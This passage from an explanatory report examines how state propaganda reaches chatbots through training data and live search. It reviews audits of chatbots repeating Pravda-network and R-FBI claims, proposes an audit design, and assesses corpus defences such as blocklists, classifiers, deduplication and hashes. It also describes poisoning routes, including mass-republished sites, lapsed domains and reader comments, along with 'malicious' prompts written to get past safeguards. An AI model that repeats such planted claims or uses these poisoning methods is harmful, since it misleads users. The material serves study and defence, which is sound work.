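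The slight negative tendency in countries with a free press may also be unintentional. Newspapers that compete for readers tend to publish more bad news, and a model could learn a more negative view of a country from them.

Developers' tuning is harder to rule out. If a company tunes its model less thoroughly in Chinese than in English, or follows different rules for political questions in the two languages, the answers could differ even if the training text did not. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because every copy received the same tuning, but the comparisons of commercial models lack this control. Together, the six studies make a good case that state media influences models through training data, but they do not show how much it contributes to the gap in any particular commercial model.

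They also do not show that a government set out to influence language models. Waight and colleagues believe the effect so far has been an unintended by-product of propaganda that governments wrote for their own citizens. They worry that governments will now see a reason to influence models deliberately.

A company that holds the training data could settle many of these questions by running the wording search on its own corpus. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* calls for more openness about what goes into that data. Without it, an outside auditor of a commercial model has to rely on open corpora, which may differ from the model's training data, and on the small part of the training text that the model can recite.

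## Testing chatbots, and telling training data from live search

Anyone can question a chatbot, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. Most public evidence about planted content in AI therefore comes from audits in which researchers ask chatbots about false claims and count how often the chatbots repeat them. These counts do not show where a chatbot got a claim.

In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story came from the Russian influence operation Storm-1516, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A chatbot that answered yes could have learned the story in training or found it through live search. It could also have agreed with the question, which contains the whole claim, or guessed wrongly.

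*LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. Links in an answer therefore do not establish whether it came from live search or training data. An answer without links may also draw on a search.

### A test that separates the sources

An auditor can tell these explanations apart by changing one condition at a time:

1. Choose some false claims that circulated well before the model's training cut-off and others that first appeared after it.
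2. Pair each false claim with a true one that is similar in subject, date and amount of news coverage.
3. Ask about each claim neutrally ("What did Grosu say about Moldovans?") and in a leading way ("Why did Grosu call Moldovans sheep?").
4. Ask every question with search off and with search on, each time in a new conversation, and save the pages that the chatbot fetched.
5. Repeat each question at least ten times.
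6. Record separately whether each answer cites a suspect site, endorses the claim, rebuts it or declines to respond.

Suppose a chatbot endorses false claims at these rates (the numbers are invented):

| False claims | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| From before the cut-off | 15% | 6% |
| From after the cut-off | 9% | 21% |

With search off, the model has no source for the newer claims, so the 9% measures how often it guesses wrongly or accepts the question's premise. If the older claims are equally plausible, these errors would account for 9 of their 15 percentage points, and the other 6 may come from training data. Search lowers the rate for older claims, perhaps because fact-checkers have addressed them by now, and raises it for newer ones. An auditor who tested equal numbers of old and new claims only with search on would report 13.5% and miss both effects.

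Testing true claims as well as false ones shows whether a chatbot can tell them apart. Two chatbots might each endorse 10% of false claims, but if one confirms 90% of the true claims and the other only 20%, the second endorses few false claims mostly because it rarely confirms any claim. Comparing answers to neutral and leading questions shows how much of the error comes from the user's wording.

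An auditor needs to ask each question more than once because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot endorses a false claim one time in ten, asking once has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and asking ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Repeating the same few questions reveals little about other claims, so the auditor also needs to test many claims.

The newer claims should date from at least several months after the model's published cut-off, because developers often tune models on text newer than that. They should also be new in substance, since a new story about a secret laboratory in Ukraine may resemble one from 2022 closely enough for the model to recognise it.

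A clear difference with search off shows that the model probably learned the claim from its training data, but not which text it came from, because news reports and fact-checks also repeat the false claims they discuss. To connect the claim with a particular planted text, an auditor needs a completion test or an experiment that trains models with and without that text.

### What NewsGuard counted

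The best-known audit is *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which Sadeghi and Blachez wrote for NewsGuard in March 2025. They reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. They tested the chatbots with 15 false narratives that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

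Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of cases, gave no real answer in 18.22% and debunked it in 48.22%. These percentages match 151, 82 and 217 answers out of 450, which would be three questions about each narrative for each chatbot. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard usually asks one neutral question, one leading question and one "malicious" question meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. If NewsGuard used that method here, two thirds of the questions pushed the chatbot toward the false answer.

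All ten chatbots repeated some of the claims, and seven cited specific Pravda articles, so at least seven could search the web. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which describes live search better than training. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of his own hopes, but it does not show that the network's operators shared them or that the method had worked.

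NewsGuard has since repeated its more general test, which uses false claims in the news from many sources. *AI False Claims Monitor* covers June 2025, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July, and *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025.

| Round | Repeated the claim | Gave no real answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
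| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | about 12% | about 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the share of correct rebuttals also rose. Chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which NewsGuard called a key factor in the increase in false answers, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Excluding non-answers, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, a much smaller increase.

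The rate also jumped from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, and chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a month. NewsGuard attributed the high June figure to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran, so the choice of claims probably explains much of the variation. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims in January 2026. That is between the July and August rates and does not establish a trend.

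Scores for single chatbots are even less reliable. In August 2025, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini 16.67%. Each chatbot was tested on ten claims, each worded three ways, so these percentages represent three and five answers out of 30.

### One day in April

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, tests NewsGuard's March result. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

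Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad falsehoods that reputable media had widely debunked, and five concerned narrow details that only Pravda stories covered. The researchers judged by hand whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it referred to a Pravda site. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, compared with the 33% NewsGuard reported, and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

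The same answers can yield very different failure rates, depending on what an auditor counts:

| What counts as a failure | Answers | Share of all 416 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a Pravda link to support a false claim | 4 | 1% |
| Using a Pravda link as support, or as one side of "conflicting reports" | 14 or 15 | 3–4% |
| Supporting a false claim, with or without a Pravda link | 21 | 5% |
| Referring to a Pravda site for any reason | 34 | 8% |
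| Doing either of the last two | about 51 | 12% |

Most of the 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation. But only one of the 30 that did not use Pravda as support explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the network as one of several conflicting sources. A reader could easily conclude from these answers that the network is an ordinary news source, even though they did not endorse it.

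Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, which was 13.5% of its answers in each city. Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda links. At most four of the 21 false answers used those links as support, so at least 17 need another explanation. The chatbots may have relied on other websites, repeated the claim from their training data or accepted the question's premise.

Gemini was also the least consistent chatbot. Pairs of its answers to the same question disagreed about the false claim 17% of the time on average, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. If Gemini had endorsed every claim with the same 13.5% probability, pairs would have disagreed 2 × 0.135 × 0.865 = 23% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that Gemini was more likely to endorse some claims than others, but its answers still depended heavily on chance. An audit that asked each question only once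 could have made Gemini look noticeably better or worse.

### The argument from data voids

The questions that led to Pravda links are the main evidence for the data-void explanation. Of the 34 answers with such links, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to the researchers' own narrow questions. None were to questions about the three widely debunked claims, where Alyukov and colleagues would have expected some if grooming had worked.

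Data voids are a reasonable explanation for the links, but the test's design accounts for part of the result. The researchers based five questions on details that appeared only in Pravda stories, so a search for those details was bound to favour the network. The test shows that data voids can affect chatbots' answers, but not how often ordinary users ask questions where this would happen.

People can also create voids on purpose, as the inventors of bixonimania did. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network did this, because it copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, and they would expect a network targeting voids to concentrate on obscure subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them, and that may satisfy its operators. Both "grooming" and "data void" can apply to the same answer, because the first refers to a publisher's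 intention and the second to the state of the web.

The researchers thought it unlikely that the chatbots had made up their false answers, because the answers contained no invented web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes. But the chatbots had received the same questions, and a question that hints at a wrong answer can lead them all to the same mistake.

All the questions were in English, and the four chatbots' models are now well out of date. The study is also smaller than it looks, because its many answers came from only 13 questions. The researchers call it preliminary and recommend larger samples and other subjects.

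### Why the two audits disagree

The two audits were only weeks apart and concerned the same network, but they differed in almost every other respect:

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four, all from brands that NewsGuard had tested |
| Claims | 15 narratives spread by the Pravda network | 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard |
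| Pressure in the wording | Probably neutral, leading and malicious questions about each narrative | Broad and narrow questions, with no systematic change of wording |
| Repeated runs | Probably none, since the totals fit one run per question | Eight per question for each chatbot |
| Scoring | Repeated, debunked or no real answer | Supported or not; cited Pravda or not |
| Questions published | Not in full | In full |
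| Live search | In use by at least the seven chatbots that cited articles | Available to all four |
| Main result | 33% repeated a false claim | 5% supported a false claim |

The five NewsGuard questions that Alyukov and colleagues reused cannot explain the whole difference. They produced 160 answers in that study, and even if all 21 false answers had been among these, the rate would have been only 13%. The rest of the gap must come from NewsGuard's other questions, the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, changes to the products between the two tests, or the scoring.

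Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for scoring some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Outsiders cannot check how often this happened without the full questions and scoring rules. *Haversack of RAG*, a commentary on the security blog flyingpenguin, says NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot needed only to agree with the falsehood in a question to be counted as repeating it. If so, the 33% measures how chatbots respond to pressure rather than how often an ordinary user would encounter false claims.

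Neither audit repeated its questions with search off, so neither isolates what the models learned in training. NewsGuard's high rate may come entirely from pages that the chatbots fetched while answering. Alyukov and colleagues' low rate does not rule out that the models learned the network's claims in training, since a chatbot may have learned a false claim and then corrected it after finding a fact-check.

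DFRLab found that Common Crawl held almost none of the articles from the network's main English-language site a few months before the chatbot tests of spring 2025. The chatbots are therefore very unlikely to have learned much from that site through Common Crawl. Their training data could still have included the same stories, either from the sites that the network copied or through a developer's own crawler. But live search is a much more likely source of the Pravda links themselves.

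### How much the wording matters

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, measured how the wording of a question affects chatbots' answers. It put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, which produced 300 answers. Each of five topics had a neutral question, one that assumed a pro-Russian view and one that demanded sources for such a view.

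| Type of question | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% |
| Biased | 18% |
| Malicious | 24% |

With about 100 answers of each type, a rate of 11% is enough to show that chatbots cite these sources without encouragement. Changing the wording of the questions more than doubled that rate. ChatGPT was the most affected, citing Russian sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok cited about the same number whatever the wording.

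Citing a source does not mean endorsing it, and some of these citations may have been appropriate, since a chatbot that explains Russia's position on peace talks has good reason to quote a Russian ministry. But the categories also included state broadcasters and sites linked to Russian intelligence, and a user would want to know which kind of source a link leads to. In Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT answered a malicious question about Ukrainian war crimes partly from an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

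Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network, although other Russian sources appeared often. It is therefore doubtful that the network dominates chatbots' answers on the war. Maristany de las Casas concluded that limited access to data made it impossible to assess whether large-scale grooming was taking place.

### The Demos audit of 2026

Demos, a British think tank, tested a different Russian source in *GEO for Geopolitics*, published in July 2026. (GEO, or generative engine optimisation, is the commercial practice of making content more likely to appear in AI answers.) The source was the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), which presents itself as a human-rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

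The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, French and German, as described by Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. One narrative alleged that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, produced about 3,000 answers, enough for four per narrative in each language from each model. The answers fell into three main groups:

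| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Discussed the subject without saying that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Rejected or debunked the claims in some way | 52% |

The 16.6% is the figure to compare with other audits, but it is based on a broader definition of support than Alyukov and colleagues' 5%. Demos counted an answer as support if it treated a claim as a legitimate part of the debate, while Alyukov and colleagues did not count answers that listed a claim among "conflicting reports". The 30.9% is harder to interpret because it measures how often a warning was missing, and an answer can omit the warning without repeating anything false.

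Carl Miller, who led the research, attributes the results to live search. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) calls the tactic "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched documents. Miller distinguishes this tactic from an attack on training data. The models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links on a group of related sites, so one source could look like many. This could exploit the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues measured.

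The flyingpenguin commentary objects that Demos never tested whether the models remembered the material from training rather than finding it through live search. The links make live search likely for many of the answers, but the objection is sound for the overall rate of 16.6%. Asking the same questions with search off would have shown how much of that rate remained. The commentary also points out that the research team wrote all the questions. Few users would ask about such lurid claims unprompted, so the rate is weak evidence of how often people encounter them.

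Demos also examined the foundation's websites for signs that someone had designed them for AI. Miller reports that 98% of the pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. According to the blog flyingpenguin, this claim is based on a setting called "max-snippet:-1", which lets search engines show an excerpt of any length and which a common WordPress plugin adds by default. The blog found the same setting on Demos's own page about the report, and the page for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of election information by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), also has it. The setting therefore doesn't show deliberate targeting. The stories and links shared across the foundation's sites are better evidence of it.

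The companies' replies mostly concerned which products Demos had tested. OpenAI said that the model in the study, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only through its API, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model, Mistral Small 3.2, from its ready-made Vibe Work agent, which has built-in reasoning and context checks. A source familiar with Anthropic told Euronews that the company has a team to detect foreign influence operations and that Claude is meant to present a wide range of perspectives. Google and xAI had not replied when the article appeared.

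OpenAI's point limits what the audit can show about ChatGPT, but other companies build products on developer interfaces, and their users may not have ChatGPT's safeguards. The reply about Claude raises a different problem. Presenting several perspectives is sensible when a question is disputed, but when a story is invented it can produce the answers that Demos counted as failures, so a chatbot first has to tell the two cases apart.

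### Newer claims and newer models

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from August 2026. Chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR suggested more caution about the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results.

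A model whose training data ended before December 2025 could not have learned these narratives in training. If it rebutted them, it must have found good sources through search or recognised an implausible story. The good result is therefore mainly evidence about live search and judgment, and little evidence about how models handle older propaganda they may have absorbed. The weaker results from search summaries suggest that web access is not enough, and that much depends on how a product selects and weighs what it finds.

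The Institute of the Estonian Language tested models without search for a benchmark it released in June 2026 with Propastop, a volunteer group that monitors propaganda. The questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, and were neutral, biased or malicious, according to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points. Claude models took six of the top ten places. Mistral's models, including Medium 3.5, its newest at the time, finished in the bottom third, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*

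Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers and may have favoured those written in the style of Claude models. Propastop's experts checked its scoring, which reduces that concern but doesn't remove it. The Institute of the Estonian Language publishes the underlying data on the leaderboard's site, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so other researchers can rescore the answers if the data includes their full texts.

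Mistral also did badly in an earlier test of its consumer chatbot. In April 2026, NewsGuard found that Le Chat repeated Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods in more than half of cases, according to the OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026). Together, the two results suggest that bad search results are not the only cause, because Mistral's models also did poorly without search. This does not mean Mistral trained them on more propaganda, since a model that tends to accept what a question assumes would also do badly in both tests. Only questions about claims from after the model's training cut-off could distinguish that tendency from falsehoods learned in training.

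Tuning can also change how a model responds in different languages. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared four open models built on the same base and tuned for different language communities. They asked each model about ten wartime narratives, including denial of the killings in Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

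The models share a base, so the differences between them must come from what developers did afterwards. Ten narratives are too few to predict how other models will behave, but the result is a reason to test a model in more than the language it was made for. A Ukrainian model that rejects a false claim in Ukrainian may still accept it when a user asks in Russian, as many Ukrainians do.

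## Keeping planted content out of a training corpus

Testing a finished chatbot can reveal a planted claim, but only after the model has learned from the text. Corpus builders can screen pages before training. The check that requires the least computation compares a page's web address with a list of blocked sites before processing any of the page's text.

### Blocking domains

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus whose builders took unusual care to keep Russian propaganda out. They work for Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, and trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 34 European languages. They combined existing corpora such as FineWeb-2 and CulturaX and did no crawling of their own, so any planted text in those corpora could have reached their model too.

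Bergmanis and colleagues' software dropped every page from a list of blocked domains, whatever the page's language. The list covered outlets under European Union sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. The researchers regard this filtering as a legal obligation, because EU law has prohibited the distribution of several Russian state outlets' content since March 2022.

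A blocklist is quick to run and easy to explain, but it catches only what a known site publishes under its own address. Of the 3.1 million Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media, only 12.2% came from a known government or news site. If a builder had blocked every one of those sites, the number of matched documents left in the corpus would have been

3,100,000 × (1 − 0.122) ≈ 2,700,000

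Many of these share only official phrases with the state texts, so a builder would not want to delete them all. But even if only one in ten should be removed, the list would have missed about 270,000 such documents and caught at most 380,000.

Blocklists also remove pages they should keep. Tonneau and colleagues merged four public lists of Russian propaganda sites and tested the combined list on SWARM's 2,183 hand-labelled search results. It flagged about 137 of the 388 pages that supported a propaganda narrative, along with about 180 pages that supported none. It worked fairly well in Russian and was close to useless in German and Hindi.

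Mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations and fact-checkers hosted 69% of the supporting pages that the list missed. One of these pages, a commentary in the German daily *taz*, argued that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. Its author may simply hold that view, without anyone having planted the article. A builder who blocked *taz* to remove it would lose the rest of a national newspaper too.

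A builder can check whether a blocklist is failing by searching the finished corpus for distinctive sentences from the blocked sites. Any matches come from copies on other domains.

### Dropping whole subjects

After applying their blocklist, Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tended to occur together. Then they deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

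They cite Russian law as their justification. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and in December 2022 Russia extended its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Most Russian web text comes from Russia, so on these subjects it mainly reflects the only view people there can safely publish.

That is a good reason to distrust the text, but the filter removes text by subject, whatever its point of view, so it would also remove a report in Russian by a journalist in Kyiv or in exile. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 1.0% of the Russian pages in FineWeb-2, so Tilde's filter probably removed several times as much text as a perfect list of state outlets would have, although the two corpora differ.

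If the deleted documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens. Tilde still had plenty of Russian text, with 77.5 billion tokens remaining, but losing 4 billion would have exceeded its entire Macedonian collection of 3.6 billion.

Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues have not tested the finished model for political bias and did not train a second model without the filter, which would cost too much at that scale. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda and that they may have lost cultural detail from sources such as forums. A developer with less money could train two small models, one on data that includes the deleted groups and one on data without them, and ask both about the war in several languages.

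### Judging the text itself

A more precise filter would check whether each page supports a false or propagandist claim. Tonneau and colleagues tested several programs on this task and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of pages supporting such claims that the program flagged).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

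A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. A filter with low precision or low recall gets a low score, so it cannot get a good F1 just by flagging everything.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| SetFit, a small classifier trained on the coders' labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, a large commercial model | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

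These scores are for pages in English translation. GPT-5.4 reached 0.73, the best result in the study, when given the pages in their original languages. Two other trained classifiers scored 0.47 and 0.51. Accuracy alone would have hidden their weakness, because SetFit classified about 85% of the pages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have got about 82% right.

The small classifiers' weak results matter because few builders could afford to run a large commercial model on billions of pages. The classifiers learned from only 388 supporting pages and read only the first 512 tokens of each page, so more labels might improve them considerably. A builder could have a large model label several hundred thousand pages and train a small one to imitate it, though the small model would also learn the large one's mistakes. FineWeb's builders used this method to rate educational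 value.

Precision also depends on how common propaganda is. Coders marked 18% of the pages in SWARM as supportive, because the searches were about propaganda themes. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 99 of the other 1,795 pages, or 5.5%. Suppose a builder ran it on 100,000 political pages, of which 1% supported a propaganda narrative:

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.69 = 690
- Wrong flags: 99,000 × 0.055 ≈ 5,400

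Almost nine tenths of the flagged pages would be false positives. The true share might be lower, because the filter would probably wrongly flag ordinary political pages less often than pages found by searching for a propaganda theme. Even so, a builder who wants to use such a filter should first narrow the collection to pages about particular suspect claims.

The typical mistake of the smaller language models was to treat a page that discussed a narrative as one that supported it. This would be harmful when filtering a training corpus, because fact-checks discuss false claims at length, and a filter that deleted them along with the propaganda could leave fewer pages contradicting whatever propaganda remained. The builder can check for this by counting how many pages from fact-checking sites the filter removes and reading a sample of everything it deletes.

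People also find the distinction hard to make. The coders agreed only moderately, and a third coder had to settle 16% of the pages that two had read. They disagreed on 24% of pages about whether Western media censor important information, but on only 5% of pages about whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. A text filter therefore seems likely to work better on specific claims than on general attitudes.

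Tonneau and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making the model quote the passage that endorses a narrative before it gives its answer. Their pages date from January 2024, so anyone using the labels to build a filter would need to add newer narratives.

### What removal costs a small language

The same rule can be harmless in one language and damaging in another. Multiplying state media's share of each language in FineWeb-2 by the share of those pages that come from controlled outlets gives the text that a builder would lose by blocking all such outlets:

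| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Share of all pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Blocking all state media would remove only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, which would hardly matter. In Uyghur, it would remove a tenth of the text, including non-promotional articles on football and the weather that help a model learn the language. A developer who relied on the 2025 labels that Li and colleagues used would also block Voice of America.

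Mistakes in a text filter hurt small languages in the same way. FineWeb-2 has only about 170,000 Uyghur pages, and a filter that wrongly removed 5.5% of them would discard more than 9,000. SWARM covers only one of the five languages in the table, Arabic, so builders do not know how well such filters work in the other four.

A less drastic option is to keep the outlets but reduce their weight. Counting each article once would roughly halve the state media text that Li and colleagues found, without removing any article entirely. But state media's share of the corpus might not fall, because removing duplicates would shrink other text too. FineWeb's builders were left with 20 trillion tokens when they removed copies only within each crawl, but 4 trillion when they removed them across all crawls. A builder who wants a lower share has to set it directly, for example by limiting how many times each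 state media article can appear in training.

### Checking where a text came from

A builder can also ask how a text got onto a page and whether it has changed. Researchers have proposed many such checks, but few have been tried:

| Check | What it can catch | How a failure would show | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment of readers' comments | False text that visitors add to other people's pages | Visitors' text appears inside articles in the corpus | Proposed only |
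| Comparison of a page across crawls | Text that someone added between two crawls | The filter flags ordinary updates | Proposed only |
| Change of owner | Closed newspapers that return under new owners | New articles under an old paper's name pass as reliable | One search of two image datasets |
| Counting near-copies once | Stories that many sites republish | A model recites a text that should appear once | In wide use, but judged by model quality |
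| Content hashes | Changes between listing a file and downloading it | Many harmless files fail the check | In use for image datasets |
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Vandalism that editors soon remove | Text in the snapshot that editors removed soon after | Estimated from Wikipedia's edit records |

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should separate readers' comments from the article, so that corpus builders can drop the comments or filter them more strictly. They detected comments on only 3.4% of pages, so most of the corpus would be unchanged. But visitors also write useful text. They write everything on forums such as Explain Like I'm Five, whose posts served as examples of good text for DCLM's classifier.

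Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls. If visitors had added text between crawls, the page would count as higher risk. Honest comments are added the same way, so new text is a reason to check a page more closely but not enough to delete it.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and looking for repetitive comments. Many pages with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so better default settings there would protect a large number of sites.

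Removing duplicate documents had no effect on the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation. Tilde's method might do better because it compares paragraphs. Its software marks a paragraph as a copy if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and marks a document as a copy if more than half of its paragraphs are copies. It should recognise most lightly edited copies of an agency report, which FineWeb's method would usually miss. It should also recognise one comment pasted on thousands of pages, but not a translation or a thorough rewrite.

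Deduplication takes a lot of computing power. Tilde's English collection was too large for it, and Tilde deduplicated French and German only within each source. It later tested 965 training documents by giving the model the first half of each. The model's continuation of a long Estonian medical text resembled the original more than usual, because incomplete deduplication had left several copies of the text in the training data.

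Changes in domain ownership are harder to check at scale, because the corpus builder needs registration records for millions of domains and most sales are innocent. Checking is easier for a short list of trusted newspapers, where the builder can give each lapsed domain an end date.

Content hashes solve the narrower problem of detecting files that have changed. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The team that bought lapsed image domains persuaded the maintainers of several image datasets to publish hashes, so that people who download the pictures can reject any that have changed. Rejecting every changed picture can discard much of a dataset, however. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one dataset's original list, only 1.1 million matched their old hashes, mostly because websites had resized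 or otherwise altered the rest.

A hash can prove that the text of an archived web page has not changed since the crawl, but not that the text was true. If someone publishes a false article before the crawler arrives, the archived copy will still match its hash.

Delays, such as holding each copy of Wikipedia for a day before release, help against short-lived falsehoods. The same team also calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, because editors took 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit. That figure assumes that nobody restores the edit after its removal, and editions with fewer volunteers would benefit less.

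The open web has no such volunteers. The team considered accepting content only if many websites carry it, but the Pravda network would easily pass that test. For the test to work, a corpus builder would have to count all copies of a story as one source.

### Removing a claim after training

DFRLab considers full retraining the only way to fix a model that has learned planted text. Ordinary tuning removed most of a planted preference in Graf and colleagues' larger models but left an effect in another experiment. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular training texts without making the model worse.

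TildeOpen gives an idea of how much computation retraining requires. Training it took about 1.5 million processor-hours on 768 graphics processors, which works out to more than eleven weeks. Commercial models can take far more.

A full retrain is not always necessary, however. Developers save copies of a model during training. If the planted text appeared only in the last quarter of the data, they can return to a copy from before that point, delete the text and repeat the last quarter. The earlier copy was never trained on the text, so it has nothing to unlearn. Developers need a record of when each document appeared in training to do this. As with a full retrain, they also need to find the planted text, or the new model will learn it again.

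DFRLab recommends auditing public archives such as Common Crawl before training. It considers small developers and makers of open models most at risk because they rely on those archives and filter less. An audit costs much less than retraining. But a search for known propaganda sites would miss most of the copies on other domains, so DFRLab is too optimistic in calling the way to defend training data "clear".

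### Search engines' spam rules

Google's search spam rules cover several ways that false content benefits from a trusted site's reputation. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced policies against expired domain abuse, site reputation abuse and scaled content abuse, which means mass-producing pages to gain search traffic.

Google defines expired domain abuse as buying a lapsed domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings by hosting content of little or no value to users. In one case, a buyer in Serbia took over The Hairpin, a women-run website that had closed in 2018, and filled it with machine-written articles. The buyer admitted wanting the domain for its authority. Search Engine Journal reported that Google had removed the site from its index by March 2024.

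Such a penalty cuts off most of a site's search traffic and therefore its advertising income. It should also keep the site out of a chatbot's live search if that search uses Google's index. But Common Crawl ranks domains by their links, which a Google penalty does not remove. The definition also concerns a site's purpose and usefulness, not its truthfulness, so false articles that readers find useful could escape the penalty.

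Site reputation abuse means placing outside contributors' pages on an established site to profit from its ranking. Google began enforcing its rule against this in May 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). The owner of a penalized site must correct the problem and ask Google to lift the penalty. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving the pages to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to cause trouble. The rule thus stops the pages from benefiting from the host site's reputation but leaves the text online, where a crawler can still collect it.

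The rule is now weaker in Europe. Publishers complained that it unfairly lowered their pages in search results and cost them advertising income, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a violation could cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

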